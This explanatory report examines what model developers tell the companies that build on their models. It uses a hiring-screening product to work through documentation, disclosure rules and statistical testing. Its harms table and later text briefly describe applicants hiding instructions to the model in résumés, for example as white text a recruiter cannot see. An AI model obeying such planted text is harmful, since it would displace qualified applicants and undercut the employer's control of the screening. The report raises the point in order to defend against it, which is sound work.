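# Information sharing between AI model developers and the companies that build on their models

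## When one company trains the model and another builds the product

Many AI products come from more than one organisation. One company, the *model developer*, trains a general model, a large program that has learned from data to produce text, images or other output, and offers it to others. Another company, the *downstream developer*, adapts that model or connects it to its own software and sells the result. The finished product, or *final system*, consists of the model, the instructions and data that go into it, the filters and software around it, and any human checks on its output. EU law calls the two companies the "provider of a general-purpose AI model" and the "downstream provider".

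Information sharing here means anything the model developer tells or shows the downstream developer that helps it test its product and keep the product working properly. This can be a document, test results, notice of a problem, or access to the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a separate exchange in which rival model developers, under a March 2025 agreement, tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models.

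In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) attribute this division of labour to specialisation, since a firm that concentrates on one part of the work does that part more efficiently. To see how far the division has gone, they collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, mostly news reports, press releases and company blogs. They used a language model to extract who supplies what to whom, which produced a network of about 9,700 organisations. That number is rough, because it falls to about 4,500 when they drop organisations that hardly appear, and public documents don't record private deals. They call an organisation *upstream* of another if it supplies something that the other's AI work depends on, and they call the recipient *downstream*.

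### The organisations behind a hiring tool

A company might sell software for screening job applications without having trained a model of its own. When someone applies for a job, the software removes the name and other identifying details from the résumé, adds the job description and written instructions on how to judge the match, and sends the text to a large language model. It sends the text through an API, an interface that lets customers query a model that stays on the supplier's computers. The model returns a score with a few sentences of explanation, and the software shows the recruiter the applicants whose scores pass a cut-off.

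Four organisations contribute to that result. The model developer trained the language model. A cloud host runs the model in its data centres and sells access to it. The screening company, as downstream developer, wrote the instructions, chose the cut-off and built everything the recruiter sees. The employer bought the software, supplies the job descriptions and decides whom to interview.

Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a real product with much the same design. Employ, which sells recruitment software, anonymises each résumé and prompts a language model to act as a recruiter. The model returns a yes-or-no verdict on whether the candidate fits, and lists the candidate's strengths and any points to clarify. Employ uses closed models from outside companies and Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. It does not train its own.

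The cloud host affects whom the screening company can ask for information. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, points out that when a model is supplied through a cloud company, the maker of the final system has a contract with that company and may have none with the model developer. Schnurr also describes longer chains. The screening company might buy data from a specialist to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. Or it might build on another company's general assistant, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which itself runs on a model from OpenAI. If the product can search the web, a website's owner may not know that its pages were used in a hiring decision.

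### A product that nobody sees whole

Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described the problem with this arrangement in *Early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT* (February 2023). The model developer cannot see the full extent of the model's use once another company has adapted it, and the downstream developer took no part in making it. Neither controls the whole system or has a full view of it, which Engler thought might make errors and unexpected behaviour more likely, especially since many downstream developers may overestimate what the model can do.

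*Multi-organisational risk* is the added chance of error or harm when several organisations build a system and none understands all of it. Even a company that trained its own screening model could turn away good applicants, so the term covers only the mistakes that someone who understood both the model and the product would have caught.

How much the model developer sees depends partly on the host. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies each model into accounts run by its own staff. Model developers cannot access those accounts, so they cannot see the logs or what customers send and receive. AWS's *Data retention* describes an exception for certain models, which customers can use only if they choose a setting that lets Amazon keep usage data and share it with the model developer. Even with that setting, the developer of the hiring model would see the résumés and the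 model's verdicts, but would not normally learn what cut-off the screening company had set or whom the employer went on to interview. The default does have the benefit of keeping applicants' résumés from one more company.

Some faults arise only from the combination of the model and the product. In an invented example, a model scores résumés from 0 to 100, and two groups of equally qualified applicants both average 60. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 in the first group and 10 in the second. A model developer that compares the averages finds no difference. The company that uses the model to screen applicants then sets its cut-off at 75. If the scores follow a bell curve, 15.9% of the first group and 6.7% of the second pass, so the second group's pass rate is 0.42 times the first's. Under the four-fifths rule, a yardstick from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as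 adverse impact. With the cut-off at 60, half of each group would pass and the ratio would be 1. The disparity therefore depends on both the cut-off, which the model developer never saw, and the difference in spread, which the screening company never saw.

Hiring tools seem to have many such points where one component meets another. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, observe that a résumé parser, which turns a document into structured fields, can be unbiased by itself and still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking method and threshold. They also argue that even if all the parties cooperated fully, none would see enough to audit the combined system. That is a strong claim, and they base it on a review of literature and regulations, not on a trial in which the companies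 cooperated. In the invented case above, the screening company could find the gap by running enough varied résumés through the model with its own cut-off in place, but it would need to know that spread was worth checking and be able to afford the queries.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives more than one reason why companies in the chain don't learn about risks from each other. Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and a contract or a law might change that. But a company may also have created a risk without realising it, or the risk may come from combining the model with the product and appear only once the product is in use. A duty to disclose doesn't help in those cases because nobody has the information yet, so someone has to test the combined product and monitor it after release.

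In the Brookings commentary, Engler writes that joint development may be fine for clothing recommendations or for a writing assistant whose user reads the result, but that policymakers should carefully scrutinise other uses, including hiring, education, financial services and health care. The companies can also face lawsuits. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday, which makes human resources software, must answer claims that its tools unlawfully weeded out applicants at other companies.

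### Where the idea came from

Engler had come to the problem through European law. In September 2022 the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and its text assumed a simple chain with one provider of an AI system at one end and the system's users at the other. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, replied that real chains come in many shapes. They defined the *AI value chain* as the organisational process by which an AI system comes into being and goes into use, and they sorted it into seven types. At one end of the list a company builds a system for itself, such as a warehouse operator with its own software for allocating tasks. The types that matter most for the hiring product are these:

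- **Restricted access.** One company trains the system and sells access through an application or an API. The customer submits input and receives output, and cannot change the model. The screening company is in this position.
- **Fine-tuning.** The second company obtains the model itself and trains it further on its own data. The screening company would be here if it bought a model and trained it on, say, a collection of résumés that recruiters had already graded.
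- **Integration.** A company combines several AI systems, often from different developers, into one piece of software. A hiring product that used one model to read résumés and another to analyse recorded interviews would belong here.

The boundaries between the types were already blurring when they wrote, because OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them the model. Still, the type largely determines how much the second company can find out by itself. A company that has the model can examine it directly, while one with restricted access can only query it and study its outputs, and otherwise depends on what the supplier chooses to disclose.

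Engler and Renda describe a case in which the developer knows how its model works but has too little information to understand the risks of the deployed version, while the company that deploys it can monitor those risks but knows nothing about the model's inner workings. They wrote that this "calls for information sharing", but left open whether the market would produce it or regulators would have to require it.

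### The accountability horizon

The CEPS types mostly describe two companies at a time. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) looks at the whole chain and defines the *accountability horizon* as the point beyond which an organisation cannot see who else is involved or what they do. Most organisations know the companies they deal with directly and may know whom those companies deal with in turn, but they often know nothing about the rest of the chain.

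In the hiring example, the employer is one step away from the screening company, two from the cloud host and three from the model developer. An employer that uses Talent Fit may not know which model it uses to assess applicants, because Employ reserves the choice of model to itself and tells customers about a switch only when it thinks the switch is relevant to them. The model developer may know that the cloud host sells its model but not that anyone uses it to screen job applicants.

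A company may also know which organisations are next to it in the chain without knowing what they have done. With language models, for example, several organisations can each add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's own text. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the accountability horizon to language models and notes that each organisation sees only the instructions it added itself. The screening company may tell the model to disregard age and gender, and the model may also receive instructions from other organisations that the screening company has never read.

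Faults pass along the supply chain more easily than knowledge does. If a hosted model is biased, every product that relies on it inherits the bias, and statistical guarantees that held for one component may fail when it is combined with others. Cobbe and colleagues expect that in many cases a downstream company will learn of a problem only when its product behaves oddly, and even then it may struggle to tell where in the chain the fault arose. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how the model was developed and the setting in which it is used, and often no single organisation knows both. Cobbe and colleagues call effective risk management under these conditions "difficult if not impossible".

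That may be too pessimistic for the hiring product. Its chain is short, its purpose is fixed, and the screening company knows a good deal about the setting. The model developer holds most of the information the screening company lacks. Two of their observations still apply. Documents that describe one stage of a system's life are of limited help in understanding how the stages connect. The screening company may also be unable to operate without its supplier, whereas a supplier with many customers would lose little if one left, so a small company that asks for unpublished test results has little bargaining power.

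### The remedy in outline

In the 2023 Brookings commentary, Engler argued that model developers should voluntarily share two kinds of information with downstream developers. *Testing results* are what the model developer measured before release, along with the methods it used. *Operational results* are what is known about how the model behaves in real use, including failures, incidents and changes. For the screening company, testing results might show that the developer had tested the model only on English résumés, while operational results might include other customers' reports that it favoured longer résumés.

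Engler thought it might be best for the developer to share the model itself, so that the downstream developer could test it without restrictions. Short of that, the developer could offer more functions for testing and evaluation and lower or waive the price. A developer that doubted that its model was fit for decisions such as hiring should say so plainly and restrict such uses in its terms of service.

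Engler covers all this in a single paragraph of a short commentary and leaves open which results the developer should share, in what form and how often. He also treats the model developer as the one with information to share. That is reasonable for testing results, but operational results are harder, because a developer whose model runs on Bedrock under the default settings has no record of how customers use it. It can warn the screening company about a failure elsewhere only if another customer has reported it, so customers need to share information with the developer too. Engler called information sharing only part of the solution and said it really works only where the law also regulates the final system.

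## Working out what the downstream developer needs, and what the documentation supplies

Engler did not specify which results a model developer should share. No general list would work, because the answer depends on the product. The screening company needs figures on how a model rates people, for example, but a company that sells a writing assistant has little use for them. A downstream developer can draw up its own list by identifying the ways the final system could hurt someone and asking what it would need to know to prevent each one.

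### From harms to requests

The screening company first lists harms as events that happen to a person, such as "a qualified applicant with a foreign degree doesn't get an interview". An entry that says only "bias" is too broad, since nobody can test for it without deciding which applicants might lose out and how. For each harm, the company writes down what it would need to know and checks whether it could find that out with the access it already has. Schnurr sets a similar threshold under EU law, where a supplier must give its customer at least whatever the customer needs in order to comply and cannot reasonably obtain itself. The company sends each question it can't answer alone to whoever holds the answer.

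For the screening product, the result might look like this:

| Harm | Question | Who holds the answer | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good applicants lose interviews because the model is poor at judging people's fitness for a job | Does the developer intend the model for hiring decisions or exclude them? Has it ever tested the model on rating people? | Model developer | Public statement for a named model version |
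| Equally qualified applicants from two groups pass at different rates | What were the average and the spread of each group's scores in any test where the model rated people? | Model developer for its own tests; screening company for pass rates at its cut-off | Results with the test method, in confidence |
| Applicants lose out because they write in another language or trained abroad | Which languages and regions do the training and test data cover, and how much worse is the model outside them? | Model developer | Breakdown of data and accuracy by language |
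| The model overlooks a qualification in a long or oddly laid-out résumé | At what length and in which layouts does accuracy fall? | Model developer for known triggers; screening company for its own résumé parser | List of triggers with error rates |
| An applicant hides instructions to the model in a résumé and takes a better applicant's place | Which attacks of this kind has the developer tried, and how often did they work? | Model developer; cloud host if it adds filters | Confidential summary, or a third party's verdict |
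| An update shifts the scores, and applicants who would have passed last month now fail | Which version is running, and what will change when? | Model developer and cloud host | Notice before each change |
| The model infers an applicant's age from a graduation year and lowers the score | Does the score move when only the year changes? | Screening company | Its own test, so no request |

The company can answer the age question itself by sending the same résumé twice with different years and comparing the scores. It seems able to answer the question about two groups itself too. In the invented example of the 75-point cut-off, the two groups' scores had standard deviations of 15 and 10. If scores follow a bell curve, an estimate of a standard deviation σ from *n* résumés has a standard error (the typical size of its miss) of about σ/√(2*n*). With 100 résumés per group, the standard error is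 1.06 for the first group, 0.71 for the second, and 1.27 for the difference between them. The true difference of 5 is almost four times as large, so 200 queries would very probably reveal it.

Running 200 queries costs little. It is harder to assemble 200 résumés and make a defensible case that the two groups are equally qualified, and to know that the spread is worth comparing. A model developer that has run such a test has already done both, so the screening company should ask for the test materials as well as the figures.

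The wording of the screening company's request matters, because a developer that has only checked whether its model writes insulting jokes can truthfully answer yes to "Have you tested for bias?" The company would do better to ask for each group's average rating and standard deviation in any test where the model rated people, along with the number of texts per group, the instructions the model received and the model version. It should also ask the developer to say so if no such test exists. That may well be the case for a general model, and the company would then know it has to build the test itself.

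Suppliers can refuse some requests. Schnurr reads EU law as covering only requests that serve a specific legal duty of the customer, and worries that many speculative requests would delay answers to legitimate ones. Schnurr proposes judging requests by how much the supplied part affects the risks of the whole product. The screening company can justify many questions about the language model, because it produces the score that decides who gets an interview, but far fewer to the supplier of the recruiter's login page. A column in the company's table naming the legal duty behind each question would make the requests harder to refuse.

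### A checklist of information to ask for

A list of harms contains only what its writers thought of, so Schnurr's June 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) is a useful check for omissions. Schnurr went through the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (those for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring) and proposed, for each requirement, what a supplier might tell its customer. Schnurr offers these proposals as a first draft for discussion.

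To help the customer manage risk, the supplier would describe the model's intended purpose, the types of risk it has identified, its mitigations and the scope of its testing. For each of the training, validation and test datasets, the supplier would describe the type and general content of the data, its quality checks and bias corrections, known gaps and the results of any bias assessments. It would also report the model's average performance, how performance varies between kinds of input, over time and between settings, what can trigger a decline, and how it measured all this. The performance information would include known vulnerabilities and safeguards against attack.

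Most of the screening company's questions fit this scheme, and the company can use it to find others. The item on data gaps might prompt it to ask whether the training data included many careers with long breaks. Schnurr also includes logs, the automatic records of what a system did. A customer that reaches a model through an API usually can't see the supplier's logs, so before an applicant contests a rejection, the screening company should find out whether such logs exist and whether it could get them.

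Several items are worded so that a supplier could answer them with little detail. Schnurr asks "whether" the supplier has identified risks and, if so, which types, and the supplier could answer in a single line. The items on risk management cover the scope of testing but not its results. Schnurr asks for results only under data and performance, and for bias assessments only where they are available. A customer that wants results should therefore request them explicitly.

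CERRE says that several members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave "support and/or input" to the paper's series, but that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models through its cloud, so it would have to answer many requests of this kind. There is little sign that this interest shaped the list of categories, which covers nearly everything in the screening company's table.

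### Public document, confidential exchange or third party

Some of this information would do harm if it were public, so Schnurr matches the channel to how sensitive the information is. A public document suits general facts, such as what the model is for and roughly how it works. It also takes the least work, because the same page can serve every customer, provided it states which versions of the model it covers. Test procedures and performance figures suit a confidential exchange between the two companies, under a non-disclosure agreement and with a named contact for questions. Suppliers may regard even ordinary performance figures as commercially sensitive.

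For the most sensitive information, such as internal procedures, data sources or weaknesses an attacker could exploit, Schnurr suggests that the supplier go to a regulator or a trusted private third party. The third party would check the information, keep it confidential and give the customer some assurance. EU law doesn't yet provide for this as a substitute for telling the customer, so the supplier and customer would have to arrange it in their contract.

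A third party's verdict helps a customer decide whether to trust the model, but it doesn't help much with testing. Suppose an auditor confirms that the model developer tested the model against a range of hidden instructions and fixed the worst weaknesses. The screening company still has no attack texts to run through its own product, where the résumé parser might pick up white text on a white background that a recruiter wouldn't see. The company should accept a verdict when it only needs to choose between suppliers, but press the developer to share the attack texts in confidence when it has to repeat a test on the final system.

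Either the supplier or the customer can start the exchange. Schnurr calls information that the supplier sends unasked *push* and information that the customer requests *pull*, terms borrowed from a white paper by Allison and colleagues. Push suits facts that the customer doesn't know exist, such as a coming update, but it requires the supplier to keep a working contact for every customer. Pull suits questions that arise from a particular product. In the screening company's table, only the question about updates calls for push. The supplier probably won't volunteer the rest, because it doesn't know what the company's product does.

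When the screening company buys the model through a cloud host, Schnurr recommends that requests follow the existing contracts: the screening company asks the host, and the host asks the model developer. This avoids the need for extra agreements. But the host may not understand the question and gains little from pursuing it, so it might answer a request for standard deviations with a link to a public web page. The screening company can reduce that risk by writing a request that the host can forward unchanged and including the reason for each question.

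### Model cards and system cards

Before it sends anything, the screening company should read what the developer has already published. The usual document is the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2019. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) lists its standard sections. Most of them describe the model and its purpose, the data used to train and test it, the measures of performance, any ethical concerns and the developer's advice to users. The "factors" section lists the groups of people and the conditions across which performance might differ, and the "quantitative analyses" section should give results for each. If both sections are properly filled in, the card would answer much of the screening company's question about unequal pass rates.

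On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, the model card is a text file that serves as the model's front page. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional even when they appear in the template, so developers may leave them empty.

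A *system card* has a wider scope. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Iranzad and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an attempt to give a fuller picture of a model and the environment in which it runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also use the name for the long reports they publish with major models, which mostly cover capability and safety tests run before release. The screening company can learn a good deal from such a report about the developer's concerns and how it tested the model. But the "system" is the model as its developer configured and tested it, so no system card covers the company's résumé parser or cut-off.

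Neither kind of card reliably records what a model was built from in a form that a computer can search. The makers of PLIP, a model that links images of diseased tissue to text, used about 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge collection in which Stanford researchers later discovered hundreds of illegal images. Nobody knows whether the 32,000 included any of them. Wang and colleagues identified four published healthcare models that relied on PLIP, but they had to read papers and cards one by one, which took at least two hours per model and over 60 hours in all. If the screening company buys a fine-tuned model, it should get the names and versions of the models it was built on in writing, so that it can tell at once whether a later warning about one of them applies.

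### The EU's Model Documentation Form

General-purpose models on the EU market also have a standard documentation template, the *Model Documentation Form*. It is part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the AI Act's documentation requirement, which applies to most developers of these models. The form shows which of the European Commission's AI Office, national authorities and downstream developers may receive the answer to each field. Model developers should give downstream developers their part without being asked. The AI Office and national authorities get theirs only when the AI Office requests it and states a legal basis and a purpose.

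| Subject | Fields for downstream developers | Fields for authorities only |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, model name and versions, release dates, models it derives from | Proof that the model is authentic |
| Design | General architecture in about 20 words, size range, kinds and maximum size of input and output | Main design choices and assumptions, exact size |
| Use | Intended or prohibited uses; acceptable use policy; kinds of system the model does or doesn't suit | None |
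| Integration | Technical means, hardware and software, ways to obtain the model, type of licence | Link to the licence itself |
| Data | Kind of data, broad origin (such as web crawling or user data), cleaning and processing | How the developer selected the data; amount; subjects, regions and languages; measures against unsuitable sources and bias |
| Training | None | Stages and methods, reasons for key choices, time, computing power, energy |
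| Test results, known risks, limitations | None | None |

A regulator can find out from the form which languages the training data cover and what the developer did about bias in the data, but the screening company can't. This seems odd from the company's point of view, since it has to test a hiring product for bias. Some of this information may appear in the separate training data summary that developers must publish. The form doesn't give test results to anyone, including regulators. Of the seven questions in the harms table, the form answers part of the first, on intended use, and helps with the one on updates by identifying the version.

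Downstream developers have to ask the model's provider for anything they need that the documentation leaves out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, companies that sign the code promise to supply further information that a downstream developer needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own legal duties. They have 14 days to do so, unless circumstances are exceptional, and may still protect trade secrets. They must also publish a contact for such requests. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* web page, for example, offers separate routes for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers.

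Schnurr calls the form a natural starting point but notes that a high-risk product may need more, since the form is the same for every general model. The screening company might obtain the completed form, strike out the questions it answers and send the rest in one dated letter. But the code exempts many models under free and open-source licences, so a company that downloads one of those may have only the model card.

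### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of what developers disclose ("foundation model" is another name for a general model). The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

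The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 37 in the first edition, in 2023, and 58 in the second, in 2024, but the latest fall doesn't mean that companies became that much more secretive, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Still, companies did become less open in some ways. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's summary, adds that 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

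A screening company cares less about the average than about which items are missing:

| What the company makes public | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of its own pre-release risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Measured effect of its mitigations | 3 |
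| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities than risks because good capability scores help to sell a model, while published risks might help someone to sue. Information on data is even scarcer, especially for hosted models. Of the eight companies that did not release their flagship model's weights, all except Writer earned no points for describing the training data, including its size, languages and subject areas. A company that rents a model through an API is therefore unlikely to find a public answer to its question about languages.

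The index is a limited guide for buyers. It covers the models that companies chose as their flagships in May 2025, and newer ones have since replaced many of them, so it is better evidence of a company's habits than of its current documents. It also counts only public information, and a customer under a non-disclosure agreement may learn more. Business customers do seem to get answers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that firms building products on a model take on its risks and so look for assurances. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

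### Whether the documents are specific enough to act on

Companies did best on measures for downstream use, averaging 75%. These measures include recommended safeguards and guidance on responsible use, but a point for having such guidance doesn't show that anyone could follow it. Gao and colleagues examined this question for open models. They collected 2,347 documents from Hugging Face and the software-sharing site GitHub. They then used a keyword search to find those that discussed ethical matters, removed near-duplicates, and read and classified the remaining 265.

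They found 108 pieces of advice to downstream developers on reducing risk. About 30% were to assess the risks of their own use, and 15% were to fine-tune the model for that use, nearly always with no explanation of how. Another third were vaguer still, such as advice to take "appropriate" measures. Only the remaining 22%, on filtering the model's inputs or outputs, were concrete enough to lead to a solution. A typical example of the advice, from the card for the language model StableBeluga-13B, is that developers should carry out safety testing for their own applications before deploying them, which the screening company already knew.

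The warnings were often as general as the advice. Gao and colleagues counted 143 mentions of possible bias in a model's output, and about 38% of them did not specify the kind of bias. Some cards are more specific. The card for a model that detects toxic comments has a table of its performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities, which is close to what the screening company wants from its supplier. The card for a model that guesses personality from text includes a warning against using it for critical decisions about people in areas such as employment, which answers the first question in the harms table.

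Gao and colleagues read only documents that mentioned ethics, so their findings probably make documentation look better than it is. But their Hugging Face sample dates from December 2023, and practice could have improved since. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. They found that 498 had a card and 376 had fields specific to safety, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. The documentation of 183 contained words related to harmful bias. These figures come from keyword searches, so they measure how often a subject comes up and are little guide to how well the card treats it. Chae and colleagues do report, much as Gao and colleagues do, that many safety sections consist of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer tested the model or what failed.

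They also found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and how fully its card covered such matters (R² below 0.01, meaning that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation). Coverage depended on who had made the model. Meta and Google, for example, used far more safety-related terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. A buyer therefore can't assume that someone has already asked the difficult questions about a model just because it is widely used.

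Less popular models have even less documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a census of Hugging Face, found cards for 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards and found sample code in 17, but material on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in only 12. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) applied a stricter test and concluded that 91% of the models it inspected lacked complete information on uses. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared ten cards and three earlier surveys with 26 sets of ethical guidelines. It found plenty on capability and reliability, but little on explainability, the user's autonomy or fairness, which matters most for a hiring product.

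Templates alone don't seem to fix this. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reported that the vast majority of Hugging Face users ignored the instructions that came with the card. All these studies except the index and *Model Cards Revisited* draw on sites where people share models freely, including hobbyists with no customers. The index is therefore a better source than those studies on the paid, hosted model behind the screening product.

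### Whether downstream developers read them and test better

Counting what documents contain doesn't show whether anyone uses them, and there seems to be much less evidence on that. Gao and colleagues cite an interview study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, who named documentation as one of the biggest problems in building products with machine learning. Some of the software engineers found the documentation they received from data scientists insufficient and hard to understand, so at least some recipients do try to read it.

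Downstream developers may be looking for help with using a model rather than information about risk. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) classified the difficulties developers had when reusing other people's models. Of the 115 difficulties with guidance and documentation, 61 were requests for help with using the model, such as how to run it with a custom component or on particular hardware. Another 26 concerned missing or faulty documentation, and 18 were requests for other resources, including the original training settings. This fits with the fact that nearly every popular model card includes sample code, which is the kind of help readers ask for. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) also used interviews, but with the people who write the documentation.

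*What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, reports an experiment in which adding detailed cards to some models was followed by a moderate rise in downloads. The trial overlapped with the 2022 Thanksgiving holiday, which may have hidden part of the effect. The rise suggests that people noticed the cards, or at least that the cards made the models look more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that anyone tested more carefully afterwards. A fuller card is also weak evidence of a better model, since *Model Hubs and Beyond* found only a slight link between the two.

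An experiment on datasheets, which describe a data set much as a model card describes a model, is more encouraging. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) cites the experiment, a 2021 paper by Karen Boyd. Boyd concludes in the paper's title that datasheets help engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data. But an engineer who notices a problem may still lack the time or the access to test for it.

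None of this measures whether a company that receives better information ships a product with fewer faults. Researchers could test that directly by giving several teams the same screening tool with known faults planted in it, such as an unequal spread of scores between two groups. Half the teams would get only the public model card, and the other half would also get the developer's test results and methods. The researchers would then count how many planted faults each team found.

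## Using the model developer's test results to test the product

The screening company still has to test its own product, even if the model developer shares its test results. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, argued that a developer can improve a general model broadly and still be unable to guarantee that it will stay effective and unbiased in a particular application. The same language model might search legal documents, grade essays or detect abusive comments, and a good result on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how well it will do the others. A company could in principle test its final system without the developer's help, as Schnurr points out, but the developer's results make testing easier and can help explain why the product goes wrong.

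### What the results are good for

The most immediate use of the developer's test results is to help the screening company choose which résumés to check by hand. The company can check only a limited number, so it should focus on the kinds that the developer's test left out or that the model handled badly. If the developer tested only single-column résumés, the company might start with two-column ones, because software that extracts the text can mix up the lines of the two columns.

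The company can also reuse the developer's test documents, correct answers and marking rules. The marking rules matter because two companies that count errors differently will get different error rates from the same model. For example, "misread" could mean that the model got any detail wrong, or only a detail that changed the score. The model may have trained on published test documents, and the transparency index found that developers don't usually disclose this, so the company should add some documents of its own.

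A reported error rate also serves as a baseline. If the finished product misreads 4% of some kind of résumé, the company can't tell from that figure alone whether the model always does this. If the developer measured 1% on other documents, something about these résumés or this product has made matters worse. The company can narrow down the cause by running both sets of documents in two ways, once straight through the model with the developer's settings and once through the whole product:

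| Documents | Route | What a high error rate points to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's test set | Model alone, developer's settings | A different model version, or a setting that the developer didn't report |
| Developer's test set | Whole product | The résumé parser, the company's instructions or a filter |
| Company's résumés, retyped cleanly | Model alone, developer's settings | Content that the model handles poorly |
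| Company's résumés as they arrive | Whole product | Any of these causes, which the other runs help to separate |

Without the developer's test set and settings, the company can do only the last two runs, and it must guess the settings for one. But if it retypes 12 misread résumés with the lines in the right order and the model then reads nine correctly, the parser probably caused those nine errors.

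This kind of tracing works while the components stay separate. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts parts that fit together like Lego bricks with AI components that mix like a blended soup. Once the screening company has fine-tuned a model, it can't easily tell whether a behavior came from the original model or the new data. But it can compare the two models on the same résumés, as long as the supplier still offers the original.

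Schnurr mentions that the supplier may know of weaknesses that the screening company would not easily find, even with more testing of the final system, such as an attack that nobody at the company would think to try.

### How many applications will the product misread?

Suppose the developer reports that its model misreads 1% of documents, getting at least one job, date or qualification wrong in each. The screening product handles 100,000 applications a year, including 20,000 with two-column résumés, which the developer's test did not include. If the company applied the 1% figure to all 100,000, it would expect 1,000 misread applications a year.

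Instead, the company draws 300 of the two-column résumés at random, runs them through the product and checks the results by hand. It finds 12 misread, or 4%. The estimate for the year becomes:

80,000 × 1% + 20,000 × 4% = 800 + 800 = 1,600

So a fifth of the applications would produce half of the errors. The 4% is uncertain, because another 300 résumés would have given a slightly different count. Its 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples, is 2.3% to 6.9%. At those rates, the product would misread between about 460 and 1,370 two-column résumés a year, and between about 1,260 and 2,170 résumés in total. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, because if the true rate were 1%, fewer than one sample in 10,000 would contain 12 or more misread résumés.

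The company found the problem because it knew what the developer's test had left out. If it had drawn 300 applications from the whole pool, only about 60 would have had two columns, and it would have found 4.8 misread documents on average, compared with the 3 expected at the developer's rate of 1%. Even when the true rate is 1%, almost one sample in five has five or more misread documents, so the company would probably have concluded that the developer's figure was right for its applications.

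Even if the test had found no errors, the product could still have misread some résumés in use. When a product reads all *n* test documents correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. This is because a product with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of reading all *n* documents correctly, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 résumés without an error, the bound is 1%, so the company could still expect up to 200 misread two-column résumés a year. After 50, the bound is 6%. A product that misreads 4% of résumés would pass a test of 50 without an error about 13% of the time.

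The estimate also assumes that the developer's 1% error rate holds for the other 80,000 applications once they pass through the company's parser and instructions, so the company should check a sample of those as well. Some of the 1,600 misread applications will still get the right decision, because the error won't move their score across the cut-off. But two-column résumés are four times as likely to be misread, and if one group of applicants uses that layout more often, a larger share of that group's applications will be misread.

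### How many applications does it take to find an unfair gap?

Differences between groups usually take far more data. Suppose 20% of applicants in one group pass the screen and 17% in another. To detect the gap, the company needs a sample large enough that chance would rarely produce a difference of that size. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of declaring a gap where none exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). The standard formula for the number of applications in each group is:

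*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83) / (0.20 − 0.17)² ≈ 2,600

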